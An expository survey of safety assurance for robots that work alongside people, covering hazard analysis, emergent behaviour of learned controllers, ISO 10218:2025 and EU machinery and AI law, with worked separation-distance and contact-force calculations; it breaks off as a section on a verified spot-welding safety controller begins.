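# Assuring the safety of cooperating robots: the methods and the gap left by AI controllers

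## Cooperating robots and the evidence of safety they need

A cooperating robot shares a task with people or other robots by passing them parts, carrying a load with them or working in the same space. In a metal workshop, for example, a worker might sit across a bench from a robot arm. The arm picks a freshly cut steel plate from a rack, holds it out and lets go once the worker has a grip. The worker files the edges smooth and holds the plate out, and the arm takes it back and stacks it.

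The arm shows cooperative behaviour because its actions depend on the worker's and must be timed to fit them. For the second or so that both hold the plate, they perform collaborative manipulation, in which a robot handles one object together with a person or another robot. A controller, the software that turns sensor readings into movements, runs the arm. Engineers can write the controller's rules themselves, or they can train it on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error. Training produces a learned controller, whose behaviour nobody has written down.

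A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, treat it as the machine's share in the cause of an accident. An arm moving to the hand-over point is a hazard, but a collision also requires what they call the environmental condition, in this case a hand moving to the same point. They also repeat a 1986 division of hazards that still applies to the bench. Impact hazards include an unexpected movement or a workpiece released at the wrong moment. Trapping hazards are those where the robot pins a person against something that does not give way.

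### Degrees of interaction

Gleirscher and colleagues use a scale of four degrees from earlier work by Kaiser and colleagues. In encapsulation, a fence encloses the robot. In coexistence, there is no fence, but robot and person keep to separate areas. In cooperation, in the narrow sense of this scale, they share an area but take turns in it, as when the arm lays each plate on the bench and withdraws before the worker reaches for it. In collaboration, both are in the shared area at once, possibly very close together, as when the arm passes the plate from gripper to hand. "Alternating use" and "simultaneous collaboration" are less ambiguous names for the last two degrees, since cooperative behaviour occurs in both.

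The evidence engineers need depends on the degree of cooperation. If the robot is behind a fence, they have to show that the fence works, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot is safe, as Eder, Harper and Leonards observed in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014). Without a fence, the evidence has to cover the robot, the task and the person. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, recommends four modes for working without a fence. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the arm stays powered but stands still while someone is in the shared area, so the person and the robot take turns using it. In hand guiding, the arm moves only as the operator leads it. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm so that it never reaches a person while moving dangerously. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps force and pressure below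 limits set for each part of the body.

Industrial practice lagged behind these options. In 2020, Gleirscher and colleagues found that people and robots mostly shared a space but worked one after the other, and that companies without enough guidance and good examples were going back to barriers.

Robots also cooperate with other robots, which requires them to share workspaces, anticipate one another's motion, settle who does what and avoid interfering with one another, according to *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey of the field. Mälardalen University (2026) gives the example of a building site where a digger excavates soil, a loader moves it and a transporter takes it to the dump. Each machine can work alone, but safe operation depends on their timing, shared resources and battery levels. A second arm at the bench would raise the same problems and, unlike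 the worker, would not have the common sense to pull back when something looks wrong.

### From hazard to assurance case

Engineers usually establish safety in a fixed order, starting with a search for hazards. In a hazard and operability study, experts go through the robot's functions and apply guide words such as "too much", "too little" or "too late" to each. If the robot releases a plate too early, the plate could fall on the worker's foot, and if it moves to the hand-over point too fast, it could hit the worker's hand. Another technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, models the whole cell as a controlled process, which makes it easier to find cases where every part works as required but the result is still unsafe.

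For each hazard, the engineers then estimate the risk by multiplying the hazard's likelihood by its severity. If the risk is too high, they write a safety requirement, for instance that the arm must stop before it touches a hand. According to the University of York's *Verification of deciding requirements*, a guidance page on collaborative robots, this work usually produces a list of safety requirements that drives the design of the controller.

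The requirements lead to safety functions, which are functions whose failure immediately raises risk. At the bench, a scanner that measures the distance to the worker and a circuit that stops the arm would together form one safety function. Standards grade how reliably such a function must work, using either performance levels from a to e or the parallel scale of safety integrity levels. The function must bring the cell into a safe state, in which it can remain without causing harm. Standstill is often a safe state, but not if the arm stops while a finger is trapped under the plate.

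Then the engineers verify, by test, simulation or mathematical proof, that the functions meet the requirements, and they put the results into an assurance case. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use the older name "safety case" and the common definition of it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The claim applies only within its operating domain, the range of tasks, objects, people and conditions that it covers. An assurance case for steel plates under workshop lighting therefore doesn't show that the system is safe with glass sheets at dusk.

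Regulators are fairly concrete about what they want to see in such a case. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six UK regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The workshop was about autonomous inspection robots, but most of the answers also apply to robots at benches. The evidence should include systematic hazard analysis, simulation as well as physical trials (in restricted settings before wider use), proof that operators can intervene, and a plain statement of the argument's assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. Validation tests should also show that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other. A circuit that stops the arm without relying on the controller works the same whether the controller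 follows written rules or learned ones.

### The step that needs a list

Every later step depends on the first, which is listing the functions. Analysts apply guide words to the functions on the list, so a missing function gets none. Any hazard it brings then leads to no requirement, safety function or test, yet the assurance case can still look complete. Gleirscher and colleagues name the reliance on experts as the main limitation of these techniques, because the quality of the result depends on the analyst.

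An analyst can read written rules, but for a learned controller the material available is a record of its training and a large set of numbers. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly intend such a component to do and the explicit requirements engineers use to build and test it. They write that in an open setting it is very hard to formalise a credible set of concrete requirements, let alone a complete one. Their own method does not close this gap at the level of the whole system, because it takes the system's safety requirements as an input and its argument records as an assumption that someone has defined them correctly.

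Hazard analysis becomes harder when a robot takes instructions in ordinary language. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, point out that the analysis works through a finite list of functions, while a robot that accepts any request has no such list. They automate the search for hazards with a program that picks out the people, objects and activities in an instruction, looks up their physical attributes in rules written by experts, and prompts a language model to suggest how these attributes might combine to do harm. From 48 starting scenarios, the program produced 365 hazard scenarios. In one, a child darts into the path of a robot carrying hot soup, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup sloshes out and scalds the child. The program then derived a requirement that limits braking when the load is hot. Human raters and a second language model both preferred its hazards to those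 produced by simpler prompts.

This is an improvement, and a tired analyst could well miss the soup case. But the longer list may still be incomplete, because the experiments combined at most three risk factors at a time and the attributes came from what the experts had thought to write down.

### Emergent behaviour and its two sources

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified and that arises from training or from the interaction of several agents and their surroundings. It can be harmless or even welcome, and engineers may foresee it without having specified it. It is hardest to deal with when it is also unknown. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers who discover a hazardous emergent behaviour in a learned component to write requirements that prevent it. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't cover behaviour that engineers have not discovered.

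*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of emergence from training. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, first learned from demonstrations. When the task was to move a can to a pot, every demonstration showed the arm grasping the can, moving it and setting it down. The model then practised in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward, here 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. After this training the arm pushed the can to the pot instead of grasping it. It did much the same when the task was to place one object beside another. Pushing and grasping earned the same reward, so nothing in this training kept the model to the demonstrated method.

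The researchers count this as a success, since pushing is more efficient. For the bench it would mean that a hazard analysis of "grasp, lift, hand over" no longer describes what the arm does. The problem predates neural networks of this size. Eder and colleagues recall a 1997 experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration, but moved its hand quite differently because its grip and hand differed from the demonstrator's. They conclude that a safety assessment of the demonstration may not hold for what the robot learns from it. A controller that keeps learning after installation can also acquire new undesirable behaviour, as *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) warns, and the assurance case will already be finished by then.

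Interaction needs no learning at all. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define it formally. Let π₁ to πₙ be the policies of n agents, the rules by which each chooses its actions, and let F be a specification that is either met or not met. A property is emergent when

F(π₁ ⊗ … ⊗ πₙ) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

Here ⊗ means that the agents act together and ∧ means "and". The formula means that checking the agents one by one gives a different verdict from checking them together. The dangerous case is when every agent passes but the group fails. Altmann and colleagues trace this to designers having one specification in mind for the whole system but having to give each agent its own. Together, the individual specifications only approximate the original.

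In their deliberately small demonstration, two agents start on opposite sides of a bottleneck in a grid of squares, and each has a target on the far side. Each step costs 1 point and reaching the target earns 50. The researchers derive each agent's behaviour separately, as if the two came from different vendors, and neither agent takes account of the other. Both agents' best routes go through the same gap. Altmann and colleagues report clear losses of performance and potentially safety-critical failures across this layout and a second one, both for agents that learn and for agents that only compute a route. Removing the learned controller would therefore not remove this source of emergence.

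*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) gives the example of warehouse robots that are individually correct but block one another in the same way. Two arms at the bench might each hold one end of a plate and wait for the other to let go. This is harmless until the worker reaches in to free the plate. The interacting parts can also be inside one robot. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a high-level planner and a low-level controller with mismatched timing or representations can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone.

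### Three situations at the bench

Whether a safety function stops an unexpected behaviour depends on what the engineers listed and what the sensors measure. Three situations need separate treatment.

In one kind of unexpected event, engineers have identified the hazard but not predicted when it will occur. For example, a worker drops a file and reaches under the arm for it just as the arm swings out. The safety analysis included a collision between arm and hand, and speed and separation monitoring responds to the distance between worker and robot, whatever the reason for the reach. Conventional safety engineering is designed for such events.

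In another case, the behaviour is missing from the list but pushes a measured quantity past its limit. Suppose a learned controller has found, like the simulated arm with the can, that shoving the plate across the bench completes the hand-over sooner. The plate jams the worker's wrist against a vice. No analyst listed this behaviour, but the force at the gripper rises past the limit and the arm stops. The limit works here because engineers derived it from the harm (too much force on a wrist) rather than from the behaviour that causes it. It protects the worker only if the sensor registers the force, the arm stops in time, and standstill is a safe state, which is doubtful with the wrist still caught.

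In the remaining situation, a behaviour missing from the list does harm while every measured quantity stays within limits. The arm turns the plate in its gripper and offers it sharp edge first, at a permitted speed and with very little force. The worker grips the edge and is cut, though neither the distance measured by the scanner nor the force measured by the joints has reached its limit.

Someone who had thought of the sharp edge could have dealt with it. According to Eder and colleagues, the draft of ISO/TS 15066 already suggested redesigning workpieces to have smooth surfaces. That doesn't help at this bench, where the worker's job is to file the edges, but an engineer could require the arm to present the uncut side and add a camera to check that it does. The sharp edge would then be a listed hazard with its own measured quantity. So the boundary between the situations moves as the list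 and the sensors improve, but how to protect the worker from the next hazard left off the list remains an open question.

Some omissions are harder to fix by adding a sensor. Sinha and colleagues distinguish physical safety, keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states, from semantic safety, which depends on what things are and what people do with them. A robot that gently hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old creates a choking hazard without exceeding any limit on speed or force. They write that existing mathematics gives strong assurances of physical safety, but they consider it infeasible to enumerate the constraints for semantic safety. They also acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between the two. The sharp edge falls somewhere between them, because a camera can measure its angle, but somebody must first know that the angle matters.

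### The claimed gap

In 2014, while ISO/TS 15066 was still a draft, Eder and colleagues pointed out that it required the hardware, software, workplace and task to be final before deployment, and that it assumed engineers could predict and counter every hazardous condition in advance. They found this at odds with robots that learn new tasks from the people beside them. Building on John Rushby's idea of just-in-time certification, they proposed moving part of the assurance to the time of operation. A monitor would check the robot's current behaviour against formal safety requirements and prevent violations, so nobody would have to examine every behaviour the robot might show. They still saw "a long way to go". Theirs was a position paper without experiments, and the monitor can enforce only requirements that someone has encoded, so it could stop the shoved plate but would miss the sharp edge.

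*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety of robots with learned intelligence, distinguishes three kinds of safety. Functional safety concerns failing components, physical safety concerns contact with people, and behavioural safety concerns hazards that come from the robot's own decisions, without any component failing, in an open world that it observes only in part. The survey calls behavioural safety the newest and least codified of the three, and stresses that it adds to the other two and does not replace them. For household robots, *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) finds agendas and architectures in the existing work, but no single established method that covers assurance from end to end.

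Findings like these do not justify the stronger claim that no existing method deals with unknown emergent behaviour of AI controllers. "Least codified" describes the state of the standards, and although no single method covers the problem end to end, there could still be several partial ones. "Deals with" is also ambiguous, because it could mean predicting a behaviour or stopping the harm it causes. The force limit at the bench stops the harm without predicting the behaviour.

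The claim can be tested by asking, for each method, which unanticipated behaviours it would stop, which it would let through, and what evidence supports the answer. According to *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, any such answer must include clearly defined hazards, the authority to intervene, and evidence from the relevant conditions of learning and operation. A method that reliably stops the shoved plate shows that the claim is too broad as stated. To refute the core of the claim, a method would also have to stop the sharp edge before anyone had listed it.

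## ISO 10218:2025 and European machine law

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 sets requirements for the manufacturer of a robot arm. Part 2 sets them for the integrator, the firm that builds the arm into a working cell with a gripper, sensors and a task. ISO replaced the 2011 editions of both parts in 2025. In the European Union, a machinery law ranks above the standard and states in general terms what a machine must achieve. A manufacturer who follows an officially recognised standard may presume that the machine complies with the law.

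ISO 10218:2025 limits distance, speed and force, whatever software moves the arm. European law now has special rules for machine learning, and the strictest apply when it is used to protect people, as in a camera system trained to detect a hand. The requirements are much lighter for machine learning that only moves the arm.

### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions chapter by chapter. For cooperating robots, the largest change is that Part 2 now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for working without a fence. The 2011 edition listed four modes of fenceless work without explaining how to implement them, and the specification that later supplied the details was only guidance. The formula for the distance between person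 and robot is now in a binding annex. The tables of permitted force and pressure, which cover 29 regions of the body, are in an annex that is formally only informative, though a binding clause refers to it. Integrators must now also measure the forces and pressures that contact with the robot produces.

The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" and applies "collaborative" only to an application, which includes the workpiece and the task program as well as the arm. At the bench with the steel plates, an arm with rounded joints and force sensors may be harmless until it picks up a freshly cut plate, and the 2025 edition requires the integrator to assess the two together. The standard lists rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft coverings as ways to make contact less dangerous, but none of these suits an unfiled plate.

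For risk assessment, the 2025 edition refers integrators to ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. The new edition also expands the list of tasks to consider from 10 to 22, which now runs from commissioning and software integration to disposal. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the standard addresses hazards that are "reasonably foreseeable" in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. An integrator can therefore comply fully without addressing behaviour that nobody could have foreseen. The changes Hartmann and colleagues describe include cybersecurity, remote control and checksums for safety settings, but no requirement specific to learned controllers.

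Some of the new safety functions are still useful with learned controllers. One monitors the speed of the robot's parts, another checks that a powered arm stays still, and two more limit the arm's stopping time and stopping distance. But ISO 10218 covers only industrial uses, such as an arm in a metal workshop, and not robots for homes, hospitals or the public.

### What performance level d means

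The 2011 edition required the safety functions of every robot to meet performance level d or safety integrity level (SIL) 2, unless a risk assessment justified a different requirement. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. A class I robot has a manipulator of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves at no more than 250 mm/s. Its safety functions need only level b or SIL 1. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in class II, and its safety functions need level d or SIL 2. An arm that lifts steel plates will nearly always be in class II.

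ISO 13849-1 defines the performance levels and ties each one to a rate of dangerous failures. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone, for example when a scanner's output sticks at "clear".

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
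| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

Level d means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Across 1,000 cells that each run 2,000 hours a year, a function at the weak end of level d would fail dangerously about twice a year in total. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a person would also have to be in the arm's way before the cell's diagnostics found the fault.

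The rate covers random faults in the hardware that carries out the function. Engineers address software mistakes through rules for development and testing, and no rate measures whether they chose the right function.

### How far away the person must be

Speed and separation monitoring needs a minimum distance at which the arm must begin to stop. The standard builds it from six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

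S_h is the distance the person covers from when the sensor detects them until the arm stops. S_r is the distance the arm covers during the reaction time, before it starts to brake, and S_s is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d allows for error in the person's measured position, and Z_r for error in the robot's.

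Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the speed the standard assumes when it isn't measured, and the arm moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, the arm then travels 0.15 m in the 0.3 s it takes to stop, and the three allowances add up to 0.15 m.

S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m

S_r = 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m

S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.04 m

More than half of this distance comes from the person's movement, so slowing the arm helps only up to a point. Even an arm that moved very slowly and could stop instantly would need a separation of 1.6 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.31 m. At the bench, speed and separation monitoring can therefore cover the arm's swing from the rack, but not the last 30 centimetres of a hand-over. There the arm has to either stand still while the worker reaches for the plate or switch to power and force limiting. Another tenth of a second of reaction time would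 add 0.26 m to the distance.

A robot arm's stopping time and distance depend on its speed, load and reach. Part 1 requires the manufacturer to measure both at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of the maximum for each factor, unless the robot has the new functions that limit stopping time and distance. An integrator who uses the worst of these figures covers every motion the arm can make, including unexpected ones. Using the figures for the planned motion covers only that motion, which is reasonable if the controller follows written rules but risky if it is learned.

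### How fast the arm may hit a hand or a chest

Power and force limiting permits contact, so it needs a speed limit that keeps contact tolerable. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of these limits, sets out the derivation step by step. In the model, a robot moving at speed v collides in one dimension with a body part at rest. The robot has an effective mass m_R, the inertia a person would feel at the point of contact, and the body part has an effective mass m_H. The tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness k.

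As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. At the moment of greatest compression both move at the same speed, which follows from the conservation of momentum:

v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact. The difference is ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The spring has taken up this energy, and a spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. If F is the largest permitted force, then ½μv² = F²/2k, and the highest permitted speed is

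v = F / √(μk)

The permitted forces come mainly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly increased the pressure on 29 places on the body, in 100 healthy adults, until the person felt pain. These limits apply to quasi-static contact, where the robot clamps a body part that cannot move away. For transient contact, a brief knock after which the body part can recoil, the specification doubles the limits everywhere except on the head and face.

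The effective mass of a body part depends on its own weight and on how much of the rest of the body recoils with it. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg because the upper arm and shoulder recoil too. A thigh counts as 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull it back.

The body tables of ISO/TS 15066, whose values the 2025 edition retains, give the following results for an arm with an effective mass of 15 kg:

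| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted force, clamped | 140 N | 140 N |
| Permitted force, brief contact | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness k | 75,000 N/m | 25,000 N/m |
| Effective mass m_H | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Reduced mass μ | 0.58 kg | 10.9 kg |
| Speed limit, brief contact | 1.35 m/s | 0.54 m/s |

The arm is allowed to hit a hand at two and a half times the speed allowed for a chest, although the force limits are equal and the hand is three times as stiff. The hand is so light that the arm knocks it aside before much energy goes into the tissue, whereas the chest stays in place. There is also a limit on pressure, and the stricter of the two limits sets the allowed speed.

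The limit has to act before contact. In this model, the force on a free hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after the first touch, so a safety function that needs 100 milliseconds to react can prevent prolonged pressing but can't reduce the peak force.

### Objections to the contact limits

Zanella and colleagues object to the way the specification estimates the robot's effective mass. It takes half the mass of the moving parts and adds the payload, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg plate counts as 15 kg in every posture. The true value depends on the posture q and on the direction u of the contact:

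m_u(q) = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here M is the arm's inertia as felt at its joints, and J relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. A nearly straight arm, for instance, feels very heavy to someone who pushes on its end along its length, because the push hardly turns any joint.

They compared the two methods on a model of a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, at points 5 cm apart throughout its workspace and in 20 directions at each point. The constant mass gave speed limits between 56 and 90 per cent of the average limits from the posture-dependent mass. So the simple rule is cautious on average and reduces productivity. But it permits speeds that are too high in postures where the true mass is higher than the rule assumes, and the integrator cannot tell from a single figure which postures these are.

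A more serious objection concerns clamping. When a hand lies against something solid it cannot recoil, so all the arm's energy goes into the tissue. In the formula, m_H becomes infinite and μ equals m_R. According to Zanella and colleagues, the specification lowers the permitted force for this case but still models the hand as free to recoil. For the 15 kg arm and a force of 140 N, this gives a speed limit of 0.67 m/s, whereas the limit for a hand that cannot recoil is 0.13 m/s. For the chest the two limits are much closer, at 0.27 and 0.23 m/s, because a chest hardly recoils anyway. The flaw therefore matters most for the hand, which is the body part at risk in a hand-over.

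The review also questions the data, because the Mainz study measured slow pressing and applying a factor of two gives only a rough estimate for impacts. The specification describes its figures as based on limited experiments and open to revision, and newer studies have measured pain in actual collisions. At a given pressure limit, the permitted speed also rises in proportion to the contact area, so a plate that touches the skin along a strip of 0.2 cm² may move only a fifth as fast as a surface that touches 1 cm².

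The specification can be defended well against part of this criticism. One older criticism was that it treats every impact as fully inelastic, as if the two bodies stuck together, while real bodies bounce. Zanella and colleagues show that this makes no difference, because the force peaks before any bounce begins. They also accept that pain is a cautious criterion. Pain sets in below the level of even mild injury, so a limit that prevents pain should also prevent injury. The injury data that might be used instead come largely from corpses, crash dummies and accident reconstructions. Finally, the speed formula is not the only safeguard in the 2025 edition. An integrator who has to measure contact forces in worst-case situations should find that 0.67 m/s is too fast for a trapped hand.

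However, the value of the measurement depends on which situations are chosen, and Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators pick the critical points from experience. They suggest using simulations that predict contact forces to help find these points, and expect that validated simulations might eventually replace much of the physical testing. For a learned controller, such a simulation would have to include motions that the integrator did not expect, which is harder than computing forces along a known path.

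If a robot can't detect which part of the body it might hit, it has to move slowly enough for contact with the face to be safe. For the Panda, that means 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if clamping is possible. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a robot which reliably recognised an arm or torso with room to recoil could move more than ten times as fast. The recognition system would then be part of the safety function, and if engineers trained it on data, it would fall under the machinery law.

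### Self-evolving safety components in the Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, it applies from 20 January 2027. A 2024 amendment on emergencies in the single market and a larger July 2026 amendment on AI left that date unchanged.

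Under the Regulation, a safety component can consist of software alone. A component qualifies if it is designed or intended to fulfil a safety function, its manufacturer sells it separately, its failure would endanger people, and the machine can work without it. A trained camera system that stops a robot arm when it detects a hand fits this description if its manufacturer sells it separately.

Manufacturers cannot certify their own products in six categories, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Most of these categories cover machines with familiar mechanical hazards, such as vehicle lifts. One covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, a guide by a testing company, lists a related category for machinery with such a system built in. For both categories, a notified body, which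 is an independent organisation approved by a member state, must take part in the assessment. It may examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or inspect each unit.

A product category can be put on this list only if it presents a serious potential risk and meets at least one further condition. These further conditions include a lack of suitable standards and "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new technologies. Lawmakers thus foresaw products whose risks nobody yet knows how to assess properly. Their remedy is a second assessment by a notified body, which has to work with the same uncertain methods as the manufacturer.

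The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale, while on a broad reading it also covers a network that engineers trained once and then froze, because its behaviour evolved during training. Cristal Standards (2025), a company blog, argues for the broad reading and predicts that most machine-learning components with a safety function will need outside assessment. This is a commercial opinion with no legal force, but the question has large consequences because a cautious manufacturer would choose a frozen network. The broad reading also fits the technical problem better, because freezing a network makes its behaviour repeatable but does not show engineers what that behaviour will be.

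On either reading, the category covers software that protects people. A learned controller that only moves the arm is not a safety component under the Regulation, because it does not fulfil a safety function and the arm cannot work without it. If a conventional scanner and stop circuit protect people, the manufacturer can normally assess the whole machine itself, no matter how unpredictable the controller is.

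The Regulation's essential requirements still apply to such a controller. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The risk assessment must also cover hazards from the system's evolution, but only those foreseeable at the time of sale as part of its intended evolution. The movement space is easy to enforce, because a safety function can check the arm's position against a boundary. The task limit is harder to enforce, and staying within both limits does not make an action safe. For example, an arm can hand over a plate sharp edge first while performing its defined task inside its movement space.

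Under the Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine after sale takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification, physical or digital, is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures. A workshop that retrained the arm's controller on its own recordings could fall under this rule. The rule would not cover learning that the manufacturer had planned, even if it led to the same behaviour.

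### What the AI Act still requires of robots

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, was to impose its own requirements on high-risk AI in machinery. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moves machinery to a different section of the Act's list of product laws, so most of the Act no longer applies to machinery directly. The European Commission must instead write corresponding health and safety requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes the change as a late proposal that long remained contentious. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation becomes the primary framework for AI that performs a safety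 function in a machine.

The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, as well as its rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The rules on monitoring and reporting are the most relevant to unknown behaviour, which the recitals of the Omnibus list as an AI-specific risk called "unpredictable model behaviour". Monitoring and reporting can't prevent the first accident of a kind, but they could help prevent similar accidents at other workshops with the same controller.

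From January 2027 to August 2028, a notified body may therefore have to assess a learned safety component before detailed AI requirements for machinery apply. Until machinery has its own AI standards, the Omnibus lets a manufacturer use those written for the AI Act, once they exist and the Union has officially referenced them.

The transfer does not close the gap for learned motion controllers. The Act's high-risk class for AI in products has two conditions: the AI must be a safety component or itself a product under one of the listed laws, and the product must need third-party assessment. The amended Act counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. This definition is wider than the Machinery Regulation's and could include the bench controller. But the second condition would not be met if a conventional safety function provides the protection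 and the manufacturer assesses the machine without a third party. On this reading, the 2028 requirements would not apply to the trained controller, though they would apply to a trained hand detector used to catch its mistakes.

### Machine learning inside a safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, offers non-binding guidance for sorting these cases. It classifies an AI component by whether it takes part in a safety function, helps engineers develop one, could indirectly influence one, or is separated well enough to have no influence. The hand detector belongs at the demanding end of this scale. The learned motion controller belongs at the other end if it shares nothing with the safety function, but moves up if, for example, both run on the same computer and a fault in one could delay the other.

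The report also sorts AI components into three classes. Engineers can apply existing functional safety standards unchanged to the first class. Those standards are not enough for the second, but additional methods can establish the properties that safety requires. No known methods can establish those properties for the third. The report discusses measures for components that are difficult to verify, such as supervision by simpler software and a conventional backup that takes over. ISO and IEC began a successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements, with further parts for explanations and examples. Feng and colleagues read the 2024 report as a sign that functional safety and protection against attack are merging into one subject for AI systems.

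The performance levels show why the safety of a learned hand detector is so difficult to assure. Unfamiliar gloves or light can make it miss a hand, and engineers do not have known failure rates for such misses as they do for worn relays. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, they would need about three million hours of representative operation without a dangerous failure, and they would have to start again after retraining. Until better evidence is available, it is sensible to leave the guarding to a conventional scanner and use a learned detector only to slow the arm.

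### The same limits for any controller

The distance and contact formulas contain masses, speeds, times and forces, but no term for the controller. If the arm moves suddenly towards a worker for reasons nobody can reconstruct, a conventional safety function can still cut power to the motors and stop the arm before it reaches the worker, provided the scanner detects the worker in time. The claim that no existing method deals with unknown emergent behaviour is therefore wrong if taken literally.

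This protection depends on the figures that the integrator has put into the formulas, and a learned controller can make those figures wrong. Suppose the integrator expects hand-overs in free air and sets the speed limit at 1.35 m/s, the figure for a hand that can recoil. The controller then learns that pushing the plate across the bench is quicker, and at 1 m/s the plate pins the worker's hand against a vice. The arm is within its speed limit, but the hand cannot recoil. In the contact model, the force reaches about 1,060 N within 22 milliseconds, more than seven times the 140 N limit for a trapped hand, before the force sensor stops the arm. If the integrator had assumed that the arm might trap a hand anywhere and set the speed limit at 0.13 m/s, the same behaviour would have kept the force within 140 N.

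Posture, load and the part of the plate that touches the skin can invalidate the figures in the same way. The limits hold for any controller only if integrators set them for the worst that the arm can physically do, rather than for what they expect it to do. Safety filters can also enforce such limits in software, command by command, but they require the same figures. Slow, cautious settings are therefore much easier to justify for a learned controller than for a program that an analyst can read.

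Both formulas leave out other harms. In principle the pressure limit applies to a sharp edge, but the sensors in the arm's joints measure force and not the area over which it acts. If the worker closes a hand around the edge, most of the force is the worker's own. Prolonged contact, such as carrying a load with a robot all day, can also damage joints and muscles through strain, without any collision, and Zanella and colleagues find that existing standards do not address this. Stopping a robot can be harmful too, because one that balances on two legs falls over when its power is cut. A separate standard for such machines is still in draft.

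Releasing a load too early may be the clearest example. A 5 kg plate that falls 0.9 m from the gripper hits a foot with about 44 joules, while the limits allow the tissue of a hand to absorb about half a joule in a brief contact. The arm can drop the plate while standing still, at a permitted distance and without touching anyone. The standard has long required grippers to hold their load when the power fails, but here the gripper opens on command. An integrator could require it to stay closed until a sensor confirms that the worker has a firm grip.

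## A verified safety controller for a spot-welding cell

A standard can limit speed, distance and force, but a cell without a fence also needs a safety controller, separate software that detects hazards and switches the robot to a safer mode. The controller decides when to slow the arm, when to stop it and when work may start again. The simplest kind switches everything off whenever somebody comes near and waits for a person to press reset. This protects people well, but the frequent interruptions use up much of the time that having people and robots work together was supposed to save.

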